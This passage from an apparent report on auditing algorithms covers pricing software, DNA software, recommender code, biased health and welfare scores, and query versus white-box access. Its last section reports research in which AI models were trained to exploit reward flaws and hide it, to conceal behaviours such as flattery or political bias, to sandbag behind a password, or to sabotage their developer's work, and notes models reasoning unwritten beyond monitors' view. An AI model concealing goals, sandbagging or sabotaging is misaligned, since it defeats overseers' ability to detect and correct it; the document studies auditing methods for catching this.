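Here sₜ is the surprise at word t (the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it), Hₜ is the average surprise at that point for words drawn from the model, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. The sums run over all the words in the answer. The auditor then adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, until the scores for the whole batch roughly balance around zero. An honest provider's settings shift the scores of all the answers together, so this adjustment removes most of their effect. Answers from a substitute model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

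The company tried the test on real answers from 26 apparently honest services and simulated dishonest ones by mixing in answers from other models. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. The test almost never detected one deployment of that release when the requests imitated an ordinary user's, even with 400 requests. With fixed settings and short answers, it detected the same deployment 42% of the time with 200 requests and 71% with 400. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a service isn't substituting a closely related model.

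Two earlier methods caught none of the 10% substitutions in the company's main comparison, although the company had adapted both itself. One came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which also compares a service with a reference copy of an open-weight model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further by estimating what share of requests a substitute answers.

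An audit of 200 requests with *API-TAIL* costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so an auditor can repeat it often. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights. The test requests must also look ordinary, because a dishonest provider could recognise special ones and send them to the genuine model. Customers' real requests, if the auditor can get them, are much harder to single out.

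### Policies that keep learning

A policy that learns while in use keeps changing, so no single frozen copy can match it throughout. Its owner can give the auditor snapshots at intervals, and the auditor can query each one and compare the answers. For a policy with 225 states, querying every state takes only 225 queries per snapshot.

If the German petrol stations' software took about a year to learn not to undercut, as the delayed rise in margins suggests, an audit on the day of installation would have found nothing. An auditor who relies on snapshots assumes that the policy doesn't change in an important way and then change back between two dates. The auditor should choose the dates and give no notice of them, so that the company can't schedule updates around them.

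A snapshot also responds to a long experiment differently from the live system. If an auditor forces a price cut for 50 periods, the frozen rival follows the same rule throughout, whereas a live rival would learn from the lost sales and might change its response during the experiment. To study that learning, the auditor needs copies of the policy and the learning program, and a realistic simulation of demand.

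*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would run between reviews. For a pricing policy, the auditor could replay each week's log through the latest snapshot and request a new snapshot as soon as its prices stop matching those in the log.

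## What do code and training data reveal that behaviour does not?

An auditor who has queried a pricing policy in all nine states of the small market knows every price it will charge there, but may not know whether nine is the right number of states, how profitable each price is by the policy's own estimates, or how the policy came to charge those prices. Source code lists the inputs and the objective, model weights hold the estimates, and training data help to explain where the estimates came from. Having one of these doesn't give an auditor the other two.

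### Inputs, objectives and exceptions in source code

A pricing program's code shows every input the program reads, so an auditor can use it to check that a list of states is complete. The code also defines the objective. Suppose two programs both charge the monopoly price in every state, one because it learned badly and the other because its designer set it to maximise the two sellers' joint profit. Queries would return the same nine prices from each, but an auditor could tell them apart by reading the line that defines profit. Code is also the best place to look for exceptions. A rule that applies to one customer in a million is hard to find by querying but may be easy to see in the source file.

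New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) contained an exception of this kind. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the program in 2010 to interpret samples containing several people's DNA, and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For years the office refused to let defence experts see the code. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that a federal judge ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant evidence. The judge later lifted the order that had kept it confidential, and ProPublica published it. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* recounts that, before the code was published, the defence expert Nathaniel Adams found a function that contradicted the method the laboratory had described in court and in journals.

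FST compares two explanations of a DNA sample, one in which the suspect contributed to it and one in which the suspect did not:

LR = Pr(sample | suspect contributed) ÷ Pr(sample | suspect did not contribute).

The program calculates this likelihood ratio at 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the results. A product above 1 is evidence against the suspect. The undisclosed function checked how common the sample's DNA variants were in four reference populations. If the frequencies of the variants at a locus added up to at least 97% in any of those populations, the function removed that locus from the calculation.

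Almost anyone's DNA would fit the sample at such a locus, so for most suspects it carries little information. But if a suspect has one of the rare variants missing from the sample, the locus is good evidence of innocence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ratios at the other 14 loci multiply to 5 and the ratio at this one is 0.1. The product for all 15 loci is 0.5, which favours the suspect, but deleting this locus raises it to 5, which the office's reports would have called limited support for the prosecution.

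In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran the published program with the function on and then off, using the 439 samples of known composition from the office's own validation study. The function deleted data in 104 of them, or 23.7%. They then compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. In five of these, switching the function on made a non-contributor appear to be a contributor.

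The paper concludes that the function skewed results against innocent people, but its detailed counts support this less clearly. The office reports the lowest of each sample's four ratios, and by that ratio the program falsely implicated someone 23 times whether the function was on or off. On this measure, the function changed which innocent people the program implicated but not how many. The people it newly implicated had no way of knowing that the program had dropped evidence in their favour. The office added the function after the state's forensic commission had approved the program, and did not report the change, saying that it left the methodology unchanged.

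Reading the code was enough to find the rule, because a comment above the function describes it. But nobody could tell from the code how often the rule applied or whom it hurt, so Matthews and colleagues had to run the program on real samples. Testing could probably have exposed the rule without the code if someone had recalculated the ratios from the published method and noticed that many of them didn't match. But they would have needed a copy of the program and a reason to look.

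### What X published and what it left out

FST's code determined all of its behaviour, but much of the behaviour of a system that learns depends on what it learned from data. X (formerly Twitter) has released code for the recommender behind its "For You" feeds several times since 2023. The releases show that an auditor can have a great deal of source code and still lack much of what determines a system's behaviour.

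The 2023 release omitted key parameters, the lists of features, the model weights and the data, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. An accompanying file gave the value of each kind of reaction, with a reply worth 27 retweets. The January 2026 release also left out those values, "for security reasons", and included neither the trained model nor the training data. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes a researcher who had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. The code showed that blocking an author counted against a post, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, but not by how much.

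X's release on 13 August 2026 made its public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

| | 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value of each reaction | In an accompanying file | No | Yes |
| Model | No trained weights | No trained weights | Training code and scaled-down configurations |
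| Data | No | No | Synthetic data for experiments |

For each post, a neural network called Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed value and adds up the results. Antipov (2026) lists these values in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

| Predicted reaction | Value |
|---|---|
| Shares the post by copying its link | 20 |
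| Replies | 5 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Chooses "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

If Phoenix predicts a 2% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.001% chance of a report, together they add 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.002 − 234 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.018 to the score.

The values in the table multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of people who have reacted. X had to add a note the next day because some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports lower a typical score by less than half of what likes add to it. People can learn little from the formula without the probabilities, which come from Phoenix. Training a small version of Phoenix on made-up users can show them how the system works, but not what X's own model predicts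 about real users.

X still withholds some details to stop people from gaming the feed, and it hasn't published its advertising system or other systems outside "For You", according to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026), although a May release did include some components for ads, according to the project's own notes (X, 2026). The values also go out of date, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023, when Twitter had already changed its file once. By December 2026 the value of "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72, according to one user's report (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

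### Why no procedure can read every program

Even an auditor who has all the code is limited by the computability result mentioned earlier, that no general procedure can decide how every program will behave. If a checker could read any pricing program and correctly report whether it would ever charge the monopoly price, a seller could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite. The program would charge the monopoly price if the checker answered "never", and the competitive price for ever if it answered "at some point". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program. The same argument covers nearly any question about what programs do, a result known as Rice's theorem.

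The theorem matters less to auditors than it may seem to, because it rules out only a method that works for all programs, and an auditor usually has one program to examine. Contag and colleagues' automated search of Volkswagen's engine software worked because they knew which design to look for. A regulator could also require sellers to use simple kinds of program, such as a table of prices. The harder problem in practice is that a learned system's behaviour depends on its weights, so its code can be clear and still reveal almost nothing about how it behaves.

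### What an auditor can read from the weights

Small sets of weights are easy to read. A Q-learning seller in the nine-state market stores 27 numbers, one for each price in each state. Each number estimates the seller's total future profit, with later periods counting for less, from charging that price now and then carrying on as usual. In each state, the seller charges the price with the highest number.

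Take two sellers that punish once, and suppose that they value next period's profit at 95% of this period's and have learned the correct estimates. In the state where both charged the monopoly price, each seller's entries are:

| Price | Estimated future profit |
|---|---|
| Monopoly | 6.75 |
| Middle | 6.71 |
| Competitive | 6.67 |

A query to this state returns only the monopoly price. The weights also show that the policy rates undercutting as slightly worse, and the auditor can read this without knowing anything about demand or costs. A log of constant high prices leaves open whether the seller learned that undercutting doesn't pay or was badly tuned and never learned whether it does. The weights can help distinguish the two, because if the program never tried the middle price in this state, the entry for that price will still hold the starting value the programmer chose.

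The estimates can be wrong, though. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found sellers that kept charging high prices when a different plan would have been more profitable. An entry may also be out of date if the rival was still learning when the seller last tried that price. The weights show which estimates the policy acts on, but the auditor still has to check those estimates against the market.

Larger models are harder to understand. A credit score that adds up ten weighted facts about an applicant is as readable as the price table. If the model uses hundreds of decision trees, an auditor can follow one applicant through each tree but can't keep the whole model in mind. In a large neural network, billions of weights interact, and hardly any of them means anything alone. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have spent years trying to break them down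 into parts that people can understand.

Two of the leading teams have scaled back that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

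One of these tools is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many of these tables into one conversion for each layer of the network, from the layer's internal numbers to the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that sorts the internal activity into clusters and discards those that give poor readings. They found that this version more reliably picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result like an early one shared at a lab meeting.

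An auditor would use such a reading as a lead. Suppose the lens picked out "immigrant" while a lending model processed an application that never mentioned nationality. The model may have inferred the applicant's origin from the rest of the file, but it may not have used that inference in its decision. To find out, the auditor could alter the internal numbers that represent the concept and see whether the decision changes. This requires access to the weights and the freedom to intervene while the model runs.

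These tools may become more important even if they stay imperfect. Many auditors now rely on the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, auditors who have only the outputs can observe less of it.

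### A health score that predicted cost

If a model scores one group too low, an auditor who can read every weight can see how it computes the scores. But the reason it learned to score that way may lie in the training data, particularly in the label, which is the recorded outcome the model learned to predict.

The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that helped to choose patients for extra care. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

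Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both groups near the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

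Queries would not have explained this. The score didn't use race, so relabelling a patient from Black to white would have changed nothing, and it predicted its label about equally well for both groups. The researchers could explain it because they could see the label, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. Black and white patients with the same score did go on to cost similar amounts, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

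To confirm this explanation, the researchers trained three models on the same inputs but with different labels, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up about 12% of all patients in the data.

| Label | Black share of the highest-scoring patients |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

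Changing the label while keeping the same inputs nearly doubled the share. The score's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An index that combined predictions of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost is easy to measure, and a programme that exists to save money might reasonably look for expensive patients. But the hospital was using the score to find people who needed care, and no one who saw only the scores could tell that the label didn't match that purpose.

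### Rotterdam's welfare model and its data

Journalists rarely get this much material, but Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained both the model that Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients for fraud and data used to train it. They published the results in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The city, which had about 30,000 welfare recipients, used the model until 2021. The model ran each person's file through 500 decision trees and produced a score between 0 and 1.

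The list of 315 inputs was itself a finding, since it included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether the person played sport, and caseworkers' opinions of how well the person could persuade others. A cruder problem was that the city had reduced some of the caseworkers' written comments to a 1 if there was a comment and a 0 if there wasn't, so praise and criticism were recorded the same way. An outsider querying the finished model with ones and zeros would have had no reason to suspect this.

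Having the model let the journalists change one characteristic at a time and see the effect on the score. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. The training data helped to explain why such patterns might be unreliable. The model had learned from 12,707 past investigations, so its examples of fraud and honesty included only people the city had investigated. If investigators had mostly looked at some kinds of people, the model had few cases from which to learn about everyone else.

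Without records of which investigations had found fraud, however, the journalists couldn't retrain the model.

### Retraining to find a less discriminatory model

An auditor with the data, labels and training code can ask whether the auditee could have built a fairer model that works equally well. This matters legally because, under American employment law, an employer can lose a discrimination case if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm to the affected group.

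The search goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a measure of performance and the smallest loss of it that would matter to the auditee.
2. Train many models, varying the inputs, the label, the settings and the random starting point. Some can include a penalty, so that training minimises prediction error + λ × (gap between groups), where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap.
3. Discard the models whose performance is too low.
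4. Pick the one with the smallest gap, and measure both its gap and its performance on people who played no part in the search.

This can work because many models often perform about equally well, and ordinary training doesn't favour the one with the smallest gap. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* uses this fact to calculate the range of disparities among models of similar quality. The invented lender from earlier makes the right prediction for 151 of its 200 applicants, with a gap of 17 percentage points between the two groups' refusal rates. If a model without postcodes were right about 150 applicants and had a gap of 11 points, the lender would have to justify accepting a gap 6 points wider for one more correct prediction.

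Step 4 needs fresh data because the model with the smallest measured gap tends to look fairer than it is. With 100 applicants in each group, chance gives the measured gap a standard error of about 7 points. If an auditor trained 100 models that all had a true gap of 17 points, and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would appear to have no gap. Models tested on the same applicants make related errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always in the same direction.

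Retraining also can't supply facts that the records lack. If the lender never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid, every retrained model will lack that information too. A search that fails to find a fairer model doesn't prove that none exists, since the auditor may have tried the wrong inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues got their largest improvement from a new label, which adjusting the settings would not have produced.

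### RealPage: a case about what data went in

The data explained a disparity in the health care and welfare cases, but the US Justice Department's case against RealPage was about the use of the data itself. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the department was concerned that the software combined confidential information from landlords who compete with one another. A high recommended rent is weak evidence of this, since it could instead reflect a shortage of flats.

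RealPage agreed to a consent judgment in November 2025. *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the judgment targets the use of competitors' non-public data and the return of detailed outputs to those competitors, but does not ban algorithmic pricing. RealPage may use only historical data that is at least 12 months old, and it must limit its reporting to statewide figures and accept a court-appointed monitor. Year-old rents still help a program estimate how demand varies with the seasons, but they are a poor guide to what nearby landlords will charge next week.

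Nobody could check compliance with the age rule from the recommendations alone. The software might suggest $2,000 for a flat because similar flats are advertised at that price, or because it used last week's leases in the next building. A monitor could start with the code that fetches the data and compare each record's date with the date the software used it. A monitor who can run a copy of the system can also test this directly by changing a competitor's confidential lease from last month and requesting the recommendation again. If the recommended rent changes, the software is using data it shouldn't.

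If changing the lease record doesn't change the software's output, the monitor learns less than if it did. The lease may already have influenced the model during training, and editing the record afterwards wouldn't undo that. To find out, the monitor would need to inspect the training data, or retrain the model without the recent leases and compare the results.

Such records can also help show whether there was an illegal agreement. According to DLA Piper, a court may infer one when competitors knowingly contribute non-public data to a system that shapes one another's prices. Courts have so far differed. They allowed such a claim to proceed against the software company Yardi but dismissed two others because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged an agreement among competitors. The data can establish what each landlord contributed, but not what the landlords knew about one another's contributions.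 The same question now arises with general-purpose AI models. By default, most providers train on what users type, so competitors who ask the same model for pricing advice may be pooling confidential data. An auditor can't tell whether they are without knowing what the provider trained on.

### Where this access fails

The most ordinary obstacle to reviewing code is its size. One update to X's public code in December 2026 touched 211 files and added 15,000 lines, by Mick's count. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 50 hours to read the new lines alone, and X had published other changes the week before. AI makes this much more manageable. Mick, who appears to follow X's code mainly to advise people who post there, reads every release with Claude's help. But even with that help, he couldn't confirm whether X had turned on a new penalty for posts that fish for replies, because the last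 switch wasn't in the public code.

Reviewers may also need two kinds of expertise. To see that FST's deletion rule mattered, someone had to understand both the program and the statistics of mixed DNA. Qualified reviewers can't always use ordinary tools. According to The Markup (2021), reviewers of TrueAllele, another DNA program, could at first only take notes with pen and paper, but later won an electronic copy they could run. Someone who can only read code on a supervised screen can find a suspicious function but can't measure its effect by switching it off, as Matthews and colleagues did.

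Training data often consist of medical files, benefit claims or private messages, which an auditee can't simply publish. X's synthetic data avoid this problem, but Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records tended to erase the gaps an auditor was looking for. An auditee may also have deleted the original data, to protect privacy or save space, while the model trained on them stays in use. The auditor can then query the model and inspect its weights but can't retrain it or check the training labels.

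Companies also treat their data as trade secrets. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement. xAI, which makes the Grok models, challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled against xAI in March and that the company is appealing.

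The summaries published so far reveal very little. OpenAI's summary lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which could describe the training data of almost any large language model. Orr argues that even a more detailed list would leave out why developers chose the data and how they processed it. A similar summary of the health score's training data might have listed "insurance claims, diagnoses and prescriptions" without mentioning that the model was trained to predict cost.

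## Does more access produce better audits?

More access gives an auditor more methods to choose from, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more correct conclusions. Researchers have begun to test this by planting a fault in an AI model, giving auditors different kinds of access to it, and seeing who finds the fault.

### Two positions on query access

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on queries can't be rigorous. A large AI model has too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. Queries also reveal little about causes. If a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error.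 The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with query access can only collect conversations and look for signs of tailoring. An auditor with the weights can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers than any number of conversations that show no tailoring. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm, because it may lead people to trust a system more than they should.

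Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that query access should be the required minimum. They reason that an auditor cannot determine a model's behaviour from its training data, its training procedure or its design without the weights, because each of these can produce many different models. The auditor therefore needs the trained model, and querying it is the least intrusive way to examine it. The same test also works on any system with the same kinds of input and output, however its developer built it.

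They accept that queries can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. To decide how much further access an audit needs, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) be the amount by which an algorithm f exceeds a legal limit, such as the gap between two groups' hiring rates minus the largest gap the law allows. The algorithm complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor starts from one of two presumptions:

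- H₀: g(f) ≤ 0, so the algorithm complies unless the evidence shows otherwise.
- H₀: g(f) > 0, so the algorithm breaks the rule unless the evidence shows otherwise.

The auditor then sets an acceptable risk of error and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. Queries and a representative set of applicants are probably enough to test for a gap in hiring rates, but checking that a model no longer retains someone's deleted data may require more knowledge of how it learned. A company presumed compliant does best to disclose as little as possible, while one presumed noncompliant needs to supply evidence. New York City requires a "statistically significant" bias audit of hiring software but doesn't specify the presumption. If the software is presumed fair, no amount of data can confirm its fairness with statistical significance.

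These positions overlap. Cen and Alur agree that queries leave gaps, and Casper and colleagues say that deeper access is necessary for rigour but doesn't guarantee it. They disagree mostly about the default level of access. Casper and colleagues want deep access whenever the stakes are high enough to need close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary and would decide what else is needed based on the auditor's question. Cen and Alur overstate one argument, however. They write that the results of a query audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which isn't true if the model can recognise a test or the company supplies a copy that differs from the deployed system.

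### What an ideal auditor would gain

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's decision Y in a new case X. The auditor already has a set of answers D and the model's own explanation V, and now also gets W, the output of a tool that reads the model's internals. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

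Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictions from the information in brackets. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about the decision that the auditor couldn't already work out from everything else.

More access adds nothing if the answers to an auditor's queries already settle the question, as they do for an auditor who has queried all nine states of the small pricing market. It can't make an ideal auditor's conclusions worse, because an ideal auditor can ignore information that doesn't help. Real auditors often can't tell which information to ignore, so extra access can make their conclusions worse.

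### Four teams and one model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the programs that score AI models' answers during training, then trained it to exploit most of those flaws and to hide this when asked about it. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of one odd behaviour and list more than 90% of the related ones.

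| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Result | Elapsed hours | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, but used only queries | Yes | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries | No | Failed | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The hours for the successful teams are the time they took to find the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main set of training data.

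Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and found that one of the features that became active was linked to the invented documents. Team 3 had agreed not to use this tool. It wrote the opening words of the model's replies, as if the model were making private notes, and let the model continue. From hundreds of these replies, the team collected suspicious terms to search for in the data. It had found the documents slightly earlier, though, because the same fictional names kept appearing in them.

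The three successes are better evidence for access to data than for access to weights. Team 3 didn't use the weights, and Team 1 might not have needed them. When Marks and colleagues later put Team 1's sentence into a small program that searches text by meaning and doesn't use the audited model, one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. The sparse autoencoder did have an advantage over the search program, because it also worked on examples of the odd behaviour itself, where text search usually failed.

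No team tried to solve the problem with the weights but without the data, so the experiment can't show how much the weights help on their own. Team 4 also differed from the others in more than its access, because its members came from outside Anthropic. And with only four teams, if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the chance that it would be Team 4 would still be one in four.

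Team 4 could have succeeded with queries. When someone asked the model directly about the fictional study that had catalogued the flaws, it described the study and listed all 52 flaws. But Team 4 didn't know there was a study to ask about. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many possible explanations to consider. For example, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model separately. The other teams could check this in the data.

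### 56 models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran far more audits by using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 models from one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one side of a political issue. They gave the model each behaviour in four different ways, and trained all 56 not to confess. According to their blog post about the project, models trained on documents describing their behaviour confessed in response to about 51% of prompts before the training against confessing, and about 2% after the more effective version of it.

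The agent could always chat with the model, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. There were 896 audits per tool, 16 for each model. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so the experiment compares queries with access to the model's internals.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
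|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with assistance | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with assistance | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with assistance | 51.6% |
| Any of these three query tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Assistance" means a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The agent had the same access either way, but the best tool's success rate was about 23 points higher with assistance. Even so, these tools need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, so two auditors with "query access" may be able to do quite different things.

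The five white-box tools helped only with easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

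For individual behaviours, a white-box tool could still make a large difference. The agent found one model's political bias in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. However, with each of two assisted query tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Another behaviour appeared only with certain users. No white-box tool helped the agent find it, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users belonged to the affected group, and the agent worked out the behaviour from there.

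Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent barely used a tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation without assistance, it never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good clues. In one case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the subject of the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions.

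The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now less capable than newer ones. A better agent might make better use of the white-box tools' output, and Sheshadri and colleagues think assistance may help less as agents improve.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Governments and companies test AI models for dangerous abilities, but a model could hide such abilities by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag but behaved oddly in ways meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

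In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 hours reading test transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one model correctly, but accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. They classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

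Query methods failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary incompetence. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. Retraining worked best. A single correct example from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. However, some honest models also improved, so a higher score after retraining didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

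The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the contest, distinguishes removing sandbagging from detecting it. If testers only need to know how capable a model is, they can retrain it and measure the result, without deciding whether it was sandbagging before. But the Institute still wants to detect sandbagging because it could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. The Institute adds that outside testers often don't have the access that retraining and probes require.

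This contest is a weaker comparison of query and white-box access than it seems, because the auditors already had some white-box access in the first phase. The same people also did both phases, so they began the second with 160 hours of experience, although nobody had told them how well they had done in the first.

Querying works much better on a model that doesn't conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

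The agent's overall results exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. The human auditor found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores, which raised the number of saboteurs detected from one to three without any new evidence.

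### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that some models were harder to catch than others. Anthropic's saboteurs acted openly, whereas the Institute's sandbaggers had learned to disguise what they were doing. In an earlier practice round that Taylor and colleagues held with simpler models, the query methods mostly worked.

The way researchers plant a fault also favours some methods over others. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the training data contained documents that described the flaws the model exploited, so anyone who could search the data had a good chance of finding them. A real company's data is unlikely to contain an explanation of its model's faults. The winning tool in *AuditBench*, which let the model continue plain text, succeeded in about 85% of audits of models that had learned their faults from documents, but in only about 31% of audits of models that had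 learned them from example conversations. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a password-locked model is easier to restore than one that learned to sandbag by itself, so retraining may have looked unusually good in the sandbagging contest.

Planting a fault can damage the model in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the small models from *Pando* with a gentler method. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their reasoning no longer resembled that of the model they came from. The more general ability a model regained, the more one white-box tool improved at revealing its hidden rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools may have failed in earlier experiments because the models were damaged.

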